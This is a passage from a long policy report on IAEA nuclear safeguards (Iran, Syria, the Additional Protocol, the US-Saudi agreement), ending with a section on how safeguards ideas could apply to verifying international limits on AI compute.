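| Natanz and Kalaye, Iran | Exile group in 2002, perhaps with help from an intelligence service | Visited Natanz after six months; pressed for samples at Kalaye | Highly enriched particles, mostly from imported parts | Iran signed after the discoveries |
| Fordow, Iran | Western intelligence, then Iran's own letter in 2009 | Visited within about five weeks of the letter | No enriched uranium | Iran had stopped applying it |
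| Turquzabad, Iran | Israeli intelligence in 2018 | Took samples in 2019 | Processed uranium | Applied provisionally |
| Varamin and Marivan, Iran | Archive and other information | Took samples in 2020 after a seven-month refusal | Uranium at both sites | Applied provisionally |
| Lavisan-Shian, Iran | Satellite images of the demolition, later the archive | Took samples in 2004 and studied documents | No nuclear material | Applied provisionally |
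| Libya | Intelligence on the Khan network and Libya's own approach | Verified the program after Libya renounced it | Enriched particles on centrifuge equipment | Libya signed after disclosure |
| Deir ez-Zor, Syria | Israeli intelligence in 2007 | One visit in 2008; full access only under a new government | Processed natural uranium | None |
| South Korea | The government's disclosure in 2004 | Visited laboratories and reconstructed past work | Plutonium traces, before the disclosure | In force |

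### Whether intelligence finds and inspectors only confirm

The table seems to show that spies and exiles find secret sites and inspectors confirm what they are told, which is broadly right for large sites that a state never declared. Routine inspections did not produce the first lead to any of the main facilities in Iran, Libya or Syria. The Syrian uranium is especially strong evidence, because the IAEA knew for years that there should be fuel somewhere and still could not find it.

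Inspectors did more than confirm leads from outside. The exile group that revealed Natanz did not explain where the centrifuges came from or whether Iran had tested them. Inspectors established both by combining a gap in the uranium accounts, technical doubts and particles from a workshop. Inspectors can also show that a lead is false, as they did with the American claims about Iraq in early 2003.

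Governments also decide when to share intelligence, and with whom. The United States and Israel did not tell the IAEA about the Syrian reactor until after the bombing. Western governments tracked Fordow for years before announcing it. The IAEA might have confirmed more discoveries if it had received these leads earlier, but it would still have depended on others for the leads.

### What confirmed cases leave out

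A second reading is that public cases undercount what inspection achieves, because a program that never starts leaves nothing to find. Suppose ten governments would start secret programs if nobody inspected them, and inspections deter six. The other four build where inspectors do not go, and intelligence services find three of those programs. The public record would show three successes for intelligence and none for inspection, even though inspections had prevented six programs.

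But the record would look the same if only four governments had ever been interested and inspections had deterred none of them. These numbers are invented to illustrate that a list of discoveries cannot measure deterrence. The second reading therefore needs separate evidence.

Inspectors have found some discrepancies mainly through their own work, as they did with the particles near Damascus. In 1992, samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. In 2004 and 2005, the IAEA uncovered unreported experiments in Egypt after its staff read papers that Egyptian nuclear scientists had published. South Korea disclosed its experiments when the Additional Protocol made discovery more likely. All four cases involved declared institutions or sites, where inspectors have the strongest rights.

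The end of Iran's structured weapons program may be another example of deterrence. In 2007 US intelligence agencies judged that Iran had halted its weapons work in autumn 2003 in response to growing international scrutiny and pressure. Inspectors were taking samples at Kalaye at the time, but the United States had also just invaded Iraq, and nobody can cleanly separate the two influences. An exile group had started the scrutiny, so any deterrence came from intelligence and inspection together.

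These cases are a poor test of the Additional Protocol. Libya and Syria had not accepted it when they built their programs, and Iran was not applying it during most of its secret work. The clearest exception is the warehouse at Turquzabad, where Iran kept contaminated equipment or nuclear material while it was provisionally applying the protocol, from January 2016 until 2018. Inspectors did not look there until Israel pointed to it. A warehouse is harder to notice than an operating plant, but it is the kind of place where a state would keep the remains of a secret program.

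The evidence favors the first reading for undeclared sites and the second for places inspectors can already enter. The case for deterrence is plausible but rests on a few examples, most of them small. Inspection is also hard to replace when it stops. In June 2025 the IAEA could say how much highly enriched uranium Iran had because its inspectors had been measuring it. By November 2026 American and Israeli intelligence had been watching Iran through two wars, yet the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about the nuclear program.

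## How the IAEA judges a whole country

In Iran, Libya and Syria, inspectors mostly followed up leads about particular places. For most countries in most years, the IAEA receives no leads, but it still has to tell its Board whether the country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. Since the 1990s it has tried to judge this by looking at the country as a whole.

### From plants to countries

In the late 1980s the IAEA wrote a rulebook, the Safeguards Criteria, which fixed how often inspectors visited each type of plant and how much they checked. The rules depended on the kind and quantity of nuclear material, and they assumed that any state might be able to turn it into a weapon. Inspectors treated a reactor in a country with no other nuclear industry much the same as an identical reactor in a country that was also developing enrichment. According to the IAEA's *The Conceptualization and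 Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013), a report to its Board, these rules took little account of the state as a whole, and the failure in Iraq prompted the agency to change that.

Inspectors who check each plant separately can also miss connections between activities across the country. Suppose a university publishes research on uranium metal, a trading company tries to buy corrosion-resistant pumps, and a large building with its own power line goes up near a declared laboratory. None of these is a violation, and no plant inspection would connect them. An analyst who saw all three would at least want to ask about the building.

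### The evidence

The IAEA has a state evaluation group for every country with a safeguards agreement. A country officer leads each group, which includes specialists in the country's type of nuclear industry. The volumes below come from the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), except those for 2025, which come from Xinhua.

| Evidence | Yearly volume, all countries | Example of a check |
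|---|---|---|
| Accounting reports from states | About 700,000 entries (2014) | Does one state's export match another's import? |
| Additional Protocol declarations | About 2,100 (2014) | Does a foreign partner declare the same joint research? |
| Inspections and other field visits | Nearly 3,000 (2025) | Do the measurements match the accounts? |
| Samples | Nearly 1,000 (2025) | Do the particles fit the declared work? |
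| Commercial satellite images | Over 2,800 (2025) | Is every building on the site map? |
| Trade data | About 150 reports of refused purchases (2014) | Does the buyer have a declared use for the goods? |
| Open sources | No count | Does a scientific paper describe work with unreported uranium? |
| Information from other governments | "A very small part" of the total (2014) | Does any other evidence support it? |

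Analysts compare the depleted uranium a state reports with the IAEA's directory of radiotherapy centers, because hospital radiation machines can contain depleted uranium as shielding.

When the IAEA finds an inconsistency, it first asks the state to explain. The group then writes an evaluation report. A committee in the safeguards department reviews the report and recommends a conclusion to the director general. The Board receives the conclusions for all countries once a year.

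Comparing all of this evidence makes a false declaration harder to sustain, but most of it comes from the state itself or from the IAEA's own safeguards work, much of it at declared places. A site the state has never mentioned would show up mainly in the last four rows of the table, where the IAEA has far less evidence.

### What "no indication" means

For a country with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, the IAEA tries to make two findings. One is that it has "no indication" that the country diverted any of the material it declared. The other is that it has "no indication" that the country kept other nuclear material or work undeclared. If it can make both, it concludes that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities", which is known as the broader conclusion.

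If the IAEA can make only the finding about declared material, it concludes that "declared nuclear material" remained in peaceful activities. It uses the same wording for countries without the protocol, because it does not think it has the tools to say more about them. A conclusion that begins with "all" instead of "declared" means the agency also found the country's declarations complete.

The broader conclusion about a country rests on the IAEA having found no indication of undeclared nuclear activity. The agency acknowledges that it can offer only "credible assurance" because absolute assurance is impossible. What counts as an indication is partly a matter of judgment. The IAEA must have followed up every anomaly and found nothing it judges to be a safeguards concern, so an odd satellite image with a plausible explanation does not block the conclusion.

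As with the searches in Iraq, the value of finding nothing depends on how likely the IAEA was to notice a hidden program. For declared plants, it plans inspections to have a 20%, 50% or 90% probability of detecting a diversion, depending on the material and the type of check. For undeclared work, the 2014 report says only that the agency will describe the level of effort "in more general terms". The broader conclusion therefore combines two findings, and only the one about declared plants has a planned detection probability.

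### Reaching the conclusion and losing it

The IAEA drew its first broader conclusion for 1999, two years after the Board approved the model protocol. Other countries have waited much longer. Morocco's protocol took effect in 2011, but the IAEA did not draw the conclusion for Morocco until its statement for 2024.

In that statement, the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 of the 137 countries with both agreements. It was still evaluating whether 61 others had undeclared nuclear material or activity. The figures imply that the remaining country was one of 15 that still used an outdated agreement for states with little nuclear material. The IAEA no longer draws any conclusion for those 15. For 2025, the number of countries with the broader conclusion was again 75, and 63 were still under evaluation, according to the EU (2026).

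A country can remain under evaluation without being under suspicion, because the IAEA may be waiting for better declarations or for answers to its questions. A country that once did undeclared work can still receive the conclusion. South Korea and Libya were both among the 53 countries that had received it and moved to a lighter inspection regime by 2014, about ten years after they disclosed their secret work.

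The IAEA has to draw the conclusion again each year, so a country can lose it. Ukraine was also among the 53 in 2014. For 2025 the IAEA again could not draw the broader conclusion there, because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from verifying some declared material. The EU notes that the agency found nothing in Ukraine to suggest a proliferation concern. The IAEA is still right to withhold the conclusion when it cannot check enough, because otherwise the conclusion would mean nothing for other countries.

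### Fewer inspections afterwards

Once a country has the broader conclusion, the IAEA can reduce routine inspections there under an arrangement called integrated safeguards. For example, the old rules aimed to detect the diversion of used reactor fuel within three months, but checking the fuel is less urgent if the IAEA is fairly confident that the country has no secret reprocessing plant.

The IAEA also relies more on random and short-notice visits in these countries. An operator who cannot predict the next visit has to behave as if it might come tomorrow, so a few such visits can deter as well as a larger number of scheduled ones. Such visits would have helped at Tuwaitha, where Iraq irradiated undeclared uranium between inspections it could predict.

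In 2014, the 53 countries under integrated safeguards held 75% of all safeguarded nuclear material but used only about half of the safeguards budget. The 55 countries without an Additional Protocol in force held 2% of the material and used more than 20% of the budget. These figures probably overstate how much integrated safeguards save, because small nuclear programs are expensive to inspect for the amount of material they hold, and the countries without a protocol included Iran, which needed unusually close attention.

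The reductions also make mistakes more serious. If the IAEA wrongly concludes that a country has no secret reprocessing plant, it will check used fuel less often in a country that can extract plutonium from that fuel.

### Routes to a bomb

The IAEA writes a plan for each country, called a state-level approach, which sets out what inspectors and analysts should try to detect there. Analysts begin with an acquisition path analysis, in which they list every technically plausible route by which the country could obtain nuclear material for a weapon and break each route into steps. They consider what the country could do, but not its intentions or the design of the weapon itself.

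The 2014 report gives the example of a country with a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor. The country could divert uranium from the plant, make it into targets at a secret workshop, irradiate the targets in the reactor and extract the plutonium at a secret reprocessing plant. The IAEA would aim to detect each of the four steps, two of which would happen at declared facilities.

Analysts then estimate how long each route would take. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that the IAEA finished updating the first 53 country plans in 2016, but the agency later decided its methods needed to be more consistent. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes a revised procedure in which analysts use a standard model of a secret plant, with fixed times for processing one significant quantity of material. They sort the routes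 by duration into up to two years, two to five years, and five years or more.

The IAEA sets a detection goal for each route. Short routes and those that use highly enriched uranium, separated plutonium, enrichment or reprocessing get the highest goals and the most inspection. By mid-2025 the IAEA had applied the revised procedure to 45 countries, all of which had the broader conclusion. In almost all of them, the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell.

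The time estimates are a weak point. Even inspectors who had seen Tarmiya probably underestimated Iraq's timetable by at least a year. A standard model makes the estimates for different countries comparable, but analysts cannot use it to predict how well a particular country's engineers would do.

### A worked example

Take an invented country with a power reactor, a uranium plant and a research reactor. The IAEA describes its method without publishing its goals, so every number here is invented. If the chances of detecting the steps on a route are independent, they combine like this:

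chance of detecting the route = 1 − (1 − chance for step 1) × (1 − chance for step 2) × ...

| Route | Time | Goal | Chance at each declared step | Chance at each secret step | Whole route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Divert used fuel from the power reactor; reprocess it secretly | 1.5 years | 90% | 86% | 30% | 90% |
| B. Divert uranium from the plant; irradiate it in the research reactor; reprocess it secretly | 4 years | 70% | 35% and 35% | 30% | 70% |
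| C. Process uranium from an undeclared mine; enrich it at a secret plant | 6 years | 50% | None | 15% and 42% | 51% |

The plan follows from the table. Route A requires frequent checks of the used fuel. Route B needs only occasional random visits to the uranium plant and the research reactor. Route C has nothing declared to inspect, so the IAEA has to put its effort into trade data, satellite images, published research and short-notice visits under the protocol.

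If the analysts were too optimistic and the chance of detecting each secret step is really 5%, the chance of catching route A drops only from 90% to 87%, because most of it comes from watching the fuel. The chance of catching route B drops to 60%, and for route C it drops from 51% to 10%. The plan is least reliable for route C, which most resembles Iraq's route, and catching that route depends on the chance of detecting secret steps, which nobody can measure.

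The same arithmetic shows the risk in reducing inspections. If the analysts believed they had a 60% chance of spotting a secret reprocessing plant, they could reduce checks on used fuel until the chance of detection there fell from 86% to 75%, and still meet the 90% goal. If the true chance of spotting the plant were 5%, their overall chance of catching route A would be 76%.

A lower goal for long routes is reasonable up to a point, because analysts have six yearly evaluations in which to notice a six-year project. But if they miss a site one year because nobody has a lead, they will probably miss it the next year for the same reason.

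### The dispute over fairness and intelligence

From 2012 the IAEA's plan to tailor inspections to each country met strong opposition, most prominently from Russia. Critics feared that the agency would inspect some countries lightly and others heavily for political reasons. They also feared that governments with large intelligence services would use secret information to turn inspectors against their rivals.

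In September 2012 the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all member states, asked the director general to explain the idea. The 2013 report did not settle the matter. The IAEA held six technical meetings with member states in the first seven months of 2014 and produced the second, much longer report that August.

On discrimination, the IAEA replied that it would use the same procedures for all countries with the same type of agreement and would consider only six factors:

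- the type of agreement and the latest safeguards conclusion
- the country's nuclear industry and technical abilities
- the quality of its national accounting system
- which inspection methods are practical there
- its cooperation with the agency
- the agency's past experience there

The report judges "cooperation" by facts such as whether a state's reports arrive on time and whether inspectors get visas, although the term sounds political. The agency also promised that tailoring would give it no new legal rights. In countries without the broader conclusion, the old rules would remain the main basis for inspecting declared plants.

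This answer is good in principle, but outsiders have trouble checking it. The country plans are internal documents, and the IAEA discusses only the relevant parts with the country concerned, so a government that thinks it is getting more inspections than its neighbor cannot compare the two plans.

The IAEA replied that it already used intelligence, carefully and in small amounts. It said it would examine each claim critically, compare it with other evidence and raise it with the accused state first. It acknowledged that some of the information it had received lacked credibility. It promised to base its conclusions on its own findings and to keep the Board informed.

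The record supports both the critics and the agency. The forged documents about uranium from Niger were the kind of material that Russia had reason to fear, and inspectors helped to discredit the American case. But the IAEA would have had little chance of finding Turquzabad if it had refused intelligence. Vetting also can't correct an imbalance in which tips arrive, since the IAEA can weigh every tip fairly and still receive far more about the adversaries of the United States than about its friends.

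The dispute seems to have cooled. Russia and Brazil were among the 13 countries whose experts helped the IAEA with the revised method, including its model of a secret plant. Their participation is some evidence that countries accept a standard technical method more easily than a promise of fair judgment, but it does not show that Russia has dropped its objections to the use of intelligence.

### How often the IAEA is wrong

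Nobody knows how often the broader conclusion is wrong. There is no publicly known case of a weapons program being discovered in a country that held the conclusion at the time. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because most of these countries probably never wanted a bomb. If one of the 75 were hiding a program, an agency that always reported "no indication" would be right about 74 of them, or 99%, while missing the one program it was meant to detect.

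To calculate a miss rate, the IAEA would need to know how many hidden programs exist, which is what it is trying to find out. It learns of a miss only if a defector, an intelligence service or a new government reveals one, and that can take decades. The 2014 report mentions "a number of cases" in which evaluating all the evidence led the agency to undeclared material or activities. Those cases show that the method can work, but not how often it does, because there is no count of the cases the agency missed.

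False alarms are hard to count because the IAEA rarely accuses a country outright. It asks questions instead, and it can leave an evaluation open for years. This protects innocent countries from accusation, but it puts a country with slow paperwork in the same category as one that is hiding something.

Audits do not fill the gap, because auditors from inside and outside the safeguards department check whether its staff followed procedures rather than whether their conclusions were correct. The agency also reports that its revised path analysis gives consistent and reproducible results, but two teams can follow the same procedure and reach the same wrong answer about a plant that neither has heard of.

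The IAEA could measure part of the problem by borrowing a method from its laboratories, which analyze blank and spiked swipes without knowing which are which. It could give evaluation groups invented country files, some with traces of a secret program, and count how many of those the groups catch. This would measure how well analysts recognize the evidence they receive, but not how often a real program leaves evidence.

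## Countries that have not accepted the Additional Protocol

The IAEA can draw its broader conclusion only about countries that have accepted the Additional Protocol, which is voluntary. On June 30, 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, and 144 of them also had additional protocols, according to the IAEA. Of those 144, 138 had comprehensive safeguards agreements. The other six, the five nuclear-weapon states and India, do not have to put all their nuclear material under safeguards. The Arms Control Association still put the number of states with additional protocols at 144 in September 2026.

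The number of countries with a protocol in force is growing slowly. *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2017), a memo for the US Congress, counted 129 protocols in force, so about two countries a year have joined since. At that pace, the remaining 47 would take more than 20 years to join. Recent additions such as Timor-Leste and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines have little for inspectors to look at. Most of the 47 are similar, but the group includes several countries with large nuclear programs or a history of hiding one, as well as Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

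### What the older agreement leaves open

For a country with only the older agreement, such as Brazil or Egypt, the IAEA's yearly conclusion covers only declared material. The agency can still study satellite images and published research, but it has no routine way to follow up on what it finds. For example, the US government's assessment of Saudi Arabia mentions reports of an undeclared nuclear site near al-Uyaynah, on which Saudi officials declined to comment. There is no evidence that Saudi Arabia has broken the treaty. The IAEA can ask about the site, but if the answer is inadequate, its only formal means of access is a special inspection. Under the protocol, it could also visit on 24 hours' notice and take samples.

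### Small quantities protocols

Unlike the Additional Protocol, a small quantities protocol reduces a state's obligations to the IAEA. It is meant for countries with almost no nuclear material, which for natural uranium means less than ten tonnes. The original version suspends both the state's duty to send an initial report and the IAEA's right to verify anything, so inspectors have no right to check the state's implicit promise that it is below the limit.

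The Board approved a revised text in 2005 that restores the report and the right to inspect, but it applies only to states that agree to the change. By mid-2025, 86 states had the revised version and 13 still had the original. Three other treaty members had no comprehensive agreement in force.

Most of these countries probably have nothing to hide. The old text becomes a problem when a country's nuclear activities expand beyond what it was meant to cover, as Saudi Arabia's did. Saudi Arabia kept the original version until 2024, although an Argentine company had been building a research reactor there and the government had announced plans to produce its own nuclear fuel. The IAEA had repeatedly asked the country to change the text. The reactor is now finished but has no fuel, according to the Arms Control Association.

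### Why states refuse

Brazil and Argentina had rival nuclear programs, partly secret, until the 1980s. In 1991 they set up a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials. Brazilian inspectors check Argentine plants, Argentine inspectors check Brazilian ones, and the IAEA inspects both. Brazil argues that these inspections are enough. In its 2008 defense strategy, it also rejected any further restrictions until the nuclear-weapon states make progress on disarmament. Argentina has objected less to the protocol but has not accepted it without Brazil.

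Brazil also wants to protect its centrifuge design and its work on a nuclear-powered submarine. In 2004 it put screens in front of the centrifuges at its Resende plant, and the IAEA settled for checking the equipment around them. Secrecy is the weakest of Brazil's reasons, because the protocol allows managed access to protect secrets like these, and Germany, the Netherlands and Japan all accepted it while running commercial centrifuge plants. The joint inspectorate with Argentina is a better argument, since each country has a strong interest in catching the other. But its inspectors mainly follow declared material, so they would have the same trouble as the IAEA finding an undeclared plant. The complaint about disarmament is fair, because the nuclear powers did promise to negotiate, but it doesn't affect how much access inspectors need.

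Egyptian governments have refused the Additional Protocol, saying they will not take on more obligations while Israel stays out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons and keeps its Dimona reactor outside safeguards. In 2025 the IAEA's General Conference adopted an Egyptian resolution urging every state in the Middle East to join the treaty and accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities. Gulf Times reports that 120 countries backed it. Egypt already does both, so the resolution would not add to its obligations.

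Jordan, Iraq and Libya also want Israel to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they have accepted the protocol. Egypt can reply that it would give up leverage and get nothing in return. That position is coherent, but almost 30 years of refusal have not persuaded Israel to join, and Egypt is now building its first nuclear power plant.

Syria's new government has given no public reason for not accepting the protocol. In September 2026 its foreign minister, Asaad al-Shaibani, told the General Conference that Syria now saw transparency as a long-term policy, and called for safeguards on all nuclear facilities in the region "without exception", a familiar reference to Israel. SANA's *Syria says IAEA decision closes 15-year safeguards file* (2026) reports no promise to accept the protocol. Syria wants nuclear power and plans to keep the 73 tonnes of uranium found in the country, under safeguards.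 It has been unusually open since July, but a later government could go back to the required minimum without breaking any commitment. Egypt and Saudi Arabia, which have not accepted the protocol either, were among the four sponsors of the resolution that cleared Syria, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board resolves issues over past Syrian nuclear activities*.

Iran signed the protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. It has twice applied the protocol voluntarily and twice stopped, in 2006 after the Board reported it to the Security Council and in 2021 after the United States had left the nuclear deal and restored sanctions. Both times Iran treated the protocol as a concession it could withdraw if it did not get what it expected in return. Ratification would have made stopping much harder to justify, because a protocol in force lasts as long as the safeguards agreement it supplements.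 Iran also objects to being singled out for rules that other countries without nuclear weapons can refuse, but unlike most of those countries, it has a record of undeclared nuclear work.

Of these countries, Saudi Arabia has explained its refusal least. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*, its energy minister said in 2019, "We want to go for the full cycle", meaning everything from mining uranium to enriching it. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has said the kingdom would build a bomb if Iran did. The government may be refusing the protocol to keep that option open, or only because it expects to get a better deal from Washington.

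### Making the protocol a condition of supply

Countries that sell nuclear technology can put pressure on states that refuse the protocol by restricting what they sell to them. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members, agreed that its members should export enrichment and reprocessing technology only to states with an additional protocol in force. The guidelines make an exception for a state that does not yet have one but is applying "appropriate safeguards agreements" with the IAEA, including a regional arrangement. This exception suits Brazil and Argentina. The guidelines are nonbinding, and the protocol requirement does not apply to exports of ordinary reactors.

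The United States went further in its own law in 2020, when Congress in effect began requiring the protocol for any new nuclear cooperation agreement unless the president sends Congress a report justifying an exception. According to Just Security, every country that signed such an agreement with the United States after that had also signed the protocol, until the Trump administration used the exception for Saudi Arabia in November 2025.

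Treaty members as a whole have never agreed to make the protocol compulsory. At their 2010 review conference, they encouraged states to accept it but called acceptance a sovereign decision. The 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without an agreed document, and the 2026 conference did not change the protocol's legal status. That September, the Arms Control Association still described the protocol as accepted best practice that the treaty does not require.

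### The US-Saudi agreement

The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in July 2026, after more than a decade of talks. Earlier rounds had stalled because Saudi Arabia would not accept the protocol or give up enrichment. The new agreement requires neither. It opens a path to enrichment in Saudi Arabia, starting with a two-year joint study. Any enrichment would be limited to 5% at first, and the limit could rise to 20% after a second study.

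Instead of the protocol, the two governments wrote a separate safeguards agreement for the IAEA to carry out. Much of its language comes from the protocol, but it applies to "covered sites", the places where the two countries work together.

| Subject | Additional Protocol | US-Saudi safeguards agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Notice for visits | 24 hours, or 2 if inspectors are already on a nuclear site | The same, on covered sites |
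| Buildings | All buildings on every nuclear site | Buildings used for joint work |
| Equipment manufacturing | Listed activities anywhere in the country | Only what relates to the cooperation |
| Trade | Listed exports, and imports if the IAEA asks | Nuclear imports from the United States and exports of covered material |
| Uranium mines and mills | Location, status and capacity | Apparently excluded if Saudi Arabia works alone |
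| Ten-year fuel-cycle plans | Yes | Yes |
| Undeclared places | Visits to resolve a question or inconsistency | No clear right to visit; the governments consult the IAEA |

In September, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi said the planned measures came close to the protocol, according to Geo News' *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers* (2026). On November 18 he called them "very satisfactory" for this specific agreement, but acknowledged that the protocol gives more access. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* points out that Grossi is running for UN secretary-general and needs the United States at least not to oppose him. His candidacy is a reason for caution about his tone, but his narrow claim about this agreement is right, because inspectors could reach any part of a covered site within hours, which is much more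 access than the older agreement gives them.

Critics object that inspectors can make these visits only to declared sites. The text requires all enrichment and reprocessing under the cooperation agreement to take place on a covered site, but a secret plant would by definition be outside the cooperation, so the rule would not apply to it. If Iraq had accepted these terms in the 1980s and Tuwaitha had been a covered site, inspectors could have entered the calutron laboratories there, but they would have gained no new right to visit Tarmiya.

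The Arms Control Association adds that the US assessment describes the measures as protection against diversion, which was not how Iraq built its program. *The Wall Street Journal* has reported that if the joint study does not support enrichment, Saudi Arabia could pursue it alone or with another partner after ten years. The special inspection terms would presumably not apply to that program.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) says that the deal meets the highest nonproliferation standards and will bring billions of dollars in business. The first claim is hard to defend, because the United States promoted the protocol as the standard. A better argument for the deal is that Saudi Arabia might otherwise buy from Russia or China with fewer conditions. The Arms Control Association doubts this, since both countries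 belong to the suppliers' group and neither has sold the kingdom enrichment technology. But they might still sell it reactors without any of the extra inspections.

Congress received the U.S.-Saudi nuclear cooperation agreement on August 24. It takes effect after Congress has been in session for 90 days, unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it, which the president could veto. Davenport's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (2026) reports that senators from both parties have objected. The Republican John Barrasso warned that the agreement would make it harder to persuade Iran to give up enrichment. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), published on December 3, forecast that the agreement would take effect later that month. Democrats won both chambers in November and could still obstruct it next year.

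Two other conditions remain. President Trump insists that Saudi Arabia first join the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognized Israel, although the text does not mention them. The IAEA's Board must also approve the safeguards agreement before any joint work begins, and it had the text for review in November.

### Who stays out

A government that plans to hide something has the most reason to refuse a voluntary measure, so the measure may be missing where it is most needed. As an invented example, suppose five of 100 countries have secret programs. Four of the five refuse the protocol, and so do some honest countries that dislike the paperwork or want to make a political point.

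| Invented case | Honest countries that refuse | Secret programs among those that refuse | Chance that a country that refuses is hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing costs nothing | 19 of 95 | 4 | 4 in 23, or 17% |
| Refusing is expensive | 4 of 95 | 4 | 4 in 8, or 50% |

In the first case, 77 of the 100 countries have accepted the protocol, but it covers only one of the five secret programs. The number of protocols in force is therefore a poor measure of how much hidden work the IAEA could find.

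The table also shows why supply conditions matter even if they never persuade a determined cheat. They bring in honest countries that would otherwise not bother, so refusal becomes a stronger warning sign. If some cheats also accept so they can buy technology, inspectors gain access to them. Exceptions for important customers make refusal a weaker warning sign, because each one gives the next country a respectable precedent for refusing. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment in its 2009 agreement with the United States, and it can ask to reopen those terms if a neighbor gets better ones.

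The actual record fits the selection problem, though not neatly. Iran, Libya and Syria did most of their secret work outside the protocol. But Brazil and Argentina have refused it for decades without any sign of a current weapons program, and the two former rivals inspect each other's plants, so their refusal is weak evidence that they are hiding anything. Saudi Arabia's refusal deserves more attention, because its leaders have talked openly about matching an Iranian bomb and have not explained what they object to in the protocol.

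## From declared nuclear sites to declared data centers

Many proposals to limit advanced AI borrow from nuclear safeguards. For instance, *Keep the Future Human* (2023) calls for an international agency modeled on the IAEA, to which the holders of AI hardware would report how much computation they perform. Such an agency would start from what governments and companies declare, as nuclear inspectors started from what governments declared.

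### Why the proposals count chips

Most of these proposals regulate AI compute, the specialized chips in data centers that companies use to train and run large AI models. They measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual steps of arithmetic. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons for focusing on compute. Outsiders can detect a large training run because it needs buildings and a great deal of power. Governments can keep advanced chips from particular buyers. The number of operations is also a measurable, if rough, guide to what a model can do.

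The alternatives to monitoring compute look worse. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that electricity has many other uses and that stored data and algorithms take up very little space. The negotiators of the model safeguards agreement chose nuclear material for similar reasons, and so left out research that used none. A limit on compute alone would likewise leave out research on better algorithms, which lets a developer achieve more with the same chips.

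Some laws already use compute thresholds. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. But Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain had all relied on developers' own figures, and none had an independent technical way to check them.

### Where negotiations stand

As of December 2026, no international agreement limits AI compute and provides for verification. In April, Ansari described the international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation. The United States and China have since agreed to much more modest measures. In September, they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

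US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The announced terms include no declarations of data centers and no inspections.

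### A draft rule for registering chips

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers think AI much smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction. Their draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a little less than developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring.

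Under the draft, every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of 16 Nvidia H100 chips) would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster, working at half its capacity, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴. An owner could therefore still carry out small projects on undeclared chips.

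Each state would submit a register of the chips in these clusters within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. The register would give the chips' location, type and quantity, how they are connected and, where available, their serial numbers. The state would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. States could not split up a cluster to avoid the rule, and separate machines would count as one cluster if fast links joined them.

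Broken chips would stay on the books until inspectors had certified their destruction. Iraq's undocumented destruction of its weapons shows why this matters.

### Correctness and completeness for AI

A data center's declaration is correct if the center does what its owner says, and a country's declaration is complete if it omits no large clusters or uses. Baker and colleagues adapted an IAEA framework to divide the problems of verifying correctness and completeness into four subgoals.

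| Subgoal | What the inspectors must establish | Problem | Closest nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.A | The owner really did the declared work | Correctness | Measuring declared uranium |
| 1.B | The declared work obeys the rules | Correctness | Checking that a plant stays below an agreed enrichment limit |
| 2.A | A declared cluster did no other large-scale work | Completeness | Iraq's use of a declared reactor to irradiate undeclared uranium |
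| 2.B | No undeclared large clusters exist | Completeness | The secret laboratories at Tuwaitha and the plant at Tarmiya |

The last subgoal covers both undeclared clusters inside known data centers and clusters at separate sites. Iraq's enrichment program used both kinds of hiding place.

A cheat has to get past the inspectors at only one of these four points. Suppose inspectors had a 90% chance of catching each of the first three kinds of violation, but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden cluster. A careful cheat would build a hidden cluster, so the whole system would have about a 20% chance of catching it, even if the other three figures rose to 99%. Baker and colleagues note that a state could also combine small violations of different kinds, which complicates this calculation.

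They list six sources of evidence. Three are technical:

- security features built into chips, which could keep trustworthy records of what the chips did
- taps on the cables between chips, which could show whether the traffic matches the declared work
- power meters and other sensors, which could be used to estimate how much work the chips did in total

The sensors would allow a kind of bookkeeping much like the nuclear version:

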